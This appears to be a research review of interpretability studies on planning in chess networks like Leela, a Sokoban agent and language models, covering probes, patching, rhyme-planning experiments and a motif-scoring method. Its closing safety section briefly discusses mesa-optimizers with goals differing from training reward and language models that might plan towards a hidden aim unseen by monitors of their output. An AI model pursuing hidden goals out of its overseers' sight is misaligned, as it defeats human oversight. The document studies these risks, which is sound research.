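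Even good reconstruction wouldn't show that the features match BT4's own computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a simple layer that computes absolute values. When one example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original layer processed it like any other input. Chess data also contains many repeats, because every ordinary game begins from the same position and many follow popular openings. Lin and colleagues trained on 800 million squares from Lichess games, or about 12.5 million boards. Unless they removed duplicates, some of their features may have memorised openings that BT4 itself processes like any other position. Removing a feature from the real network shows that the feature's output matters, but not that BT4 produces that output under the conditions in the feature's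 label.

The paper presents its work as the first sparse decomposition of both the MLPs and the attention of a transformer. The 2026 conference version of He and colleagues' paper mentions an early attempt on a toy transformer, so the claim is safest if limited to full-sized networks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also offers the combination of transcoders and Lorsa for a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and lists which pairs of features make one position attend to another. A similar list for BT4 would show why h7 attends to the bishop on d3, or why g6 attends to h4.

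## What chess lets researchers check, and whether findings carry over

Researchers could test most of the doubts about the BT4 pathways with a few lines of code, for example by moving one knight or comparing a feature with a rule. Chess makes such tests unusually easy, but it's less clear how well the results carry over to networks that don't play chess.

### What a program can decide

Researchers can grade a chess move in ways they can't grade the next word of an essay. The rules determine whether a piece is pinned, so a program can label millions of positions, and an engine can grade the moves. Sandmann and colleagues could tell that Leela had dropped the correct move because each puzzle came with its solution.

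Chess positions are also easy to edit in small ways. A researcher can add a pawn and leave the other 63 squares unchanged, whereas changing one word in a sentence often changes the grammar or the number of tokens. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to screen such edits, and this method should be useful wherever a weak and a strong model do the same task. Because language models come in many sizes, it is one of the easier ideas to carry over from chess.

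The networks themselves are also good subjects. Leela's developers built it to win games, not as an exercise for interpretability researchers. Litman points out that because AlphaZero never saw a human game, researchers can use it to test whether networks arrive at human concepts by themselves, whereas a language model may have picked them up from human text.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on people, engines and language models, distinguishes how good a decision is from evidence about how it was made. It concludes that neither the searchless model's strong play nor the look-ahead found in Leela establishes what such systems do in general. In chess, though, researchers can collect evidence about both the decision and the process on the same position.

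### Where the domain gets in the way

Ready-made puzzle labels describe motifs that people recognise, which limits the experiments researchers can run. In his interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. When his team intervened on one of the moves, Leela's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as if one working attack were enough. A proper experiment would have given valuable evidence on whether Leela compares lines, but the team never ran one because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles. Jenner doubted that Lichess's puzzle tags included "two routes to the same mate".

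Edits can also produce boards unlike anything in the training data. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) gave small language models tic-tac-toe boards that no legal game can reach. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models still suggested ordinary moves. An ordinary move therefore doesn't show that a network processes an edited board as it would a real one. The problem should be milder when researchers delete a queen from a chess position, because the resulting board is usually legal. They could check by training a probe to distinguish edited boards from real ones.

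Move strength can also confound the results. A fork that wins a queen is nearly always a good move, so a component that supports good moves will seem to support forks, as Litman's knight head did. Directions for related concepts cause a similar problem, as the placebo in the pin study showed. Chess lets researchers separate forks from good moves, because some forks are bad. In the first section's example, with a black rook on d8, Nc7+ is a fork that loses to checkmate. A program could collect good forks, bad forks, and good and bad non-forking moves by the same piece, using Stockfish to evaluate them.

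The remaining difficulties appear when researchers move to language models. Leela has a vector for h4 before any piece moves there, and its policy head scores a move from just two squares, so researchers know where to look. A language model has no token for a word it hasn't written yet. Even in chess, a model trained on game records has no vector for h4. Jenner told Filan that anyone looking for planning in such a model would have to rely on a probe's imperfect reconstruction of the board.

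Leela also chooses a move in one pass and never has to carry out the follow-up. A language model runs once for every token and reads its own output, so it can revise a plan halfway through, or write the plan down and consult it later. An experiment on a single pass covers only part of how a language model plans.

### Scoring an explanation on unseen positions

Researchers can also use chess to test explanations written in words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why one move is better than another and scored each answer by whether it held in positions the model hadn't seen.

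They took 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that keeps a modest advantage and a weaker move that loses it. Stockfish played on from both, which produced three groups of boards:

- *Positives* follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- *Negatives* follow the weaker move.
- *Nearby negatives* follow the best move, but the player throws the advantage away later.

A model sees four positive and four negative boards, then proposes a motif as a short program that returns True or False for any board. Press and Golubev run the program on eight new boards from each group. The program should return True on positives and False on the rest, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

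Suppose the motif is "White has a knight on d5", and it correctly classifies seven of eight positives, all eight negatives and one of eight nearby negatives. It scores 12.5%. The best move put the knight on d5, and the knight is still there after White has wasted the advantage, so its presence explains little.

Language models mostly produced motifs of this kind when asked directly. In one case, GPT-5.5 noted that White had bishops on c1 and g2. Press and Golubev's alternative, BinProp, has a model build a stock of motifs beforehand. The model proposes one program at a time. BinProp keeps a program if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with motifs already in the stock. To explain a move, BinProp picks the motifs that best combine this general usefulness with a good fit to the example boards.

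| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |

A program that guessed at random on every board would score about 35% on average, which is higher than anything in the table. It would be right about half the time in each of the three groups, and the score is the lowest of the three accuracies. Real motifs score lower because positives and nearby negatives look alike, so a motif tends to return the same answer for both. If it returns True on 80% of each, it is right on only 20% of the negatives and can't score above 20%. The metric is therefore better for comparing two meaningful motifs than for judging how much either one explains.

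Two outside checks suggest that the score does measure something. Sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices. The 95% interval, 49.8% to 71.5%, includes an even split, so the players' support is weak. The preference rises to 77.5% on questions where they were unanimous, but leaving out the disagreements would enlarge almost any majority.

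The study has little to do with forks because it keeps only quiet positions, with no check and no immediate tactic. It does include pins, in a motif from Opus 5 that compares both sides' pins and similar line attacks. That motif is true only 1.16 percentage points more often in winning positions than in losing ones.

Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't test whether an explanation matches the engine's reasoning. They also tried an earlier method that feeds a language model the output of concept probes on Leela. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, it scored 5.1%, barely above direct prompting. That method was designed to produce commentary rather than short rules, so the low score doesn't show whether the probes work.

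Boards that narrowly fail to fit a feature's label could be very useful for testing that label. If a researcher labels a feature "royal fork", they can take a game containing such a fork and test the feature on positions where the knight stands on the same square but the queen has moved away. If the feature stays active on those boards, it needs a different label.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

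In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how boxes move. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, carrying its internal state forward.

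Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next push. A probe that read the activations at one square did nearly as well as one that read a 3 × 3 patch. Like Leela, the network seems to store information about a future move on a square involved in that move.

Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent abandon a short route for a longer one by adding the probes' directions to its activations, a kind of experiment that is missing for Leela. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. Random directions are a poor control, as the pin study showed, but success here requires the agent to solve the level by one particular route, which is a far more specific outcome than a changed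 evaluation. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 handmade designs, rotated and reflected.

In Sokoban too, being able to read information from a network doesn't mean the network uses it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy on hard levels. When the researchers edited the activations to redirect a box, it went the chosen way 49.3% of the time. Their probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. Later work by the same group found that the agent's planned path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which partly explains the low success rate.

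In 2024 the group concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something much closer to that in the network's weights:

1. The network marks squares next to boxes and targets with possible directions of movement.
2. Learned filters extend these marks a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
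3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections behind the last step in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Strengthening the filters by a factor of 1.4 let the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 grids, solve a 40 × 40 level.

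The chess studies show which squares and heads matter for look-ahead, but nobody has read the procedure off Leela's weights. The Sokoban network makes it more believable that training alone can produce a search-like procedure, but it is weak evidence that Leela has one. The Sokoban network can apply the same filters repeatedly, while Leela goes through each layer once. The Sokoban network's plans improve when researchers make it wait before acting, and it sometimes walks in circles, apparently to gain time. Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan needs only one route that works, while a chess plan has to work against every reply. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is weakest for those replies.

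### Rhymes and other plans in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them made the model end the line with words like "habit" more often and changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

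Like the BT4 work, this method follows sparse features and removes them to see what changes. The line break also resembles the follow-up square in Leela, because both hold information about something that hasn't happened yet. But the language model goes on to write its rhyme, so researchers can compare the plan with the result and check whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations on lines with two different rhymes, which is the same kind of direction as in the pin study. Adding this difference to the activations near the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at about a billion parameters.

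A few months later, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, got a very different result by separating two positions. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other, either at that last word or at the line break. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers:

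| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest models of all three families, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. The others drew on the earlier rhyme word when the rhyme was needed. This is the clearest counterpart in language models to the chess findings on information that is present but unused. TheIQ of the evidence is limited to five pairs of prompts, though a larger test with steering directions on the biggest model of each family gave the same result.

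The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues steered at whichever position worked best, including the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activation is much like changing the word itself, so a new rhyme shows that the model uses the word but doesn't show that it has planned ahead. As separate evidence of preparation, they found that when they removed the first line and the final word of the second, models could often restore a word with the right rhyme from what remained. But a line that follows "fright" is likely to be about dark things, which would make "night" a good guess without any planning.

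In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, much as information in Leela moves from the follow-up square to the square of the first move. When researchers patched heads one at a time, one head stood out in Leela, but no single head had a measurable effect in Gemma. When Ma and Rui replaced five of Gemma's heads together, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions, nearly as many as when they replaced everything at the line break in the best layer.

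Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard in which a planned word must cause its own appearance and also shape the words before it. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. In Qwen-3 models, switching off features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The later word affects the choice of the earlier one, as the rook mate on h4 affects the choice of Ng6+. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this task reliably.

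When writing couplets, the same models could aim for a rhyme but hardly prepared for it. After Hanna and Ameisen steered them towards a new rhyme, the words the models wrote leading up to it made it no easier to reach than the original words did. The researchers also found different mechanisms for different tasks, and describe the planning as piecemeal. Leela's L12H12 is more general than these mechanisms, although its effect is concentrated in sacrifices.

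Training may explain the difference. Leela learned to predict the results of a search, so looking ahead directly reduced its errors. A language model in pretraining is given the correct next word even after a wrong prediction, so failing to plan rarely adds to its errors. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may create more pressure to plan. If so, chess networks are a better guide to language models trained with reinforcement learning than to the ones in these studies.

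*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that signs of planning in two language models weaken sharply for tokens further ahead, as Cruz found for later moves in Leela. However, the language result comes from predicting future tokens from activations, and Hanna and Ameisen caution that future tokens can be predictable without planning. For example, a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan, even though its output is easy to predict many steps ahead.

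Researchers have studied forks less outside chess. In tic-tac-toe, a fork is a move that creates two winning threats at once. Nagar and Tan report that their language models represented forks and other strategic situations only weakly. Reinforcement learning made the models much better at choosing moves, but probes for strategic situations did no better afterwards. Similarly, even a linear probe detected forks poorly in Chess-GPT. The weak representation Nagar and Tan found partly reflects their method, since they looked mainly at whether a concept dominated a two-dimensional map of the activations, and a concept can be present and useful without doing so.

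### Is the chess work useful for AI safety?

Jenner writes that the look-ahead results are scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Part of the motivation was to learn how to interpret complex algorithms without tracing every detail. Jenner still likes that goal, but doubts that a vague understanding of an algorithm would make a system safer. A probe would probably be an easier way to find a dangerous component.

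The other motivation was learned search. Safety researchers worry about networks that search for ways to achieve an explicitly represented goal, partly because the goal could differ from the one their designers intended. Jenner thinks Leela probably has no explicit representation of a goal, since it could search with chess-specific heuristics without representing "winning". Jenner also told Filan that the chess findings are "unusually clean" and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

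Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest case for board games and puzzles. They describe their Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and say that it settles whether such systems exist. Its internal preferences differ from its training reward, which includes a small penalty for every step. The values in the path channels don't depend on path length, and the network tends to choose shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner. Whether this answers Jenner depends on how explicit the goal has to be. A stricter test would be to replace the learned goal with another, such as pushing boxes into corners, and check whether the same machinery pursued it.

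Hanna and Ameisen study language models directly. A model that plans without writing anything down could work towards a hidden aim without alerting the people who monitor its output. They found little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the planning they did find increased with model size. That trend is a reason to keep measuring, but the results are weak evidence about the far larger models now in use.

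Jenner suggested that the chess work could be a first step towards such studies, and Ma and Rui cite it among the results that motivated their study. Its contribution was limited, because probing and patching were standard tools before Jenner's team applied them to Leela. It gave researchers an example of the tools working, and practice in ruling out other explanations.

Press and Golubev hope that explaining engines' moves will help players improve, and the small experiment with four grandmasters offers some support for this. Press and Golubev also suggest using BinProp to explain why one long run by an AI agent succeeds while a similar one fails, though so far they have applied it only to board games.

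The most direct application is in building chess networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues against training a network only to imitate a search, citing the finding that Leela's last layers override winning moves, and develops a different training method. Sandmann and colleagues observed the override in a smaller network of the same family, so even this application depends on the finding carrying over from one chess network to another.
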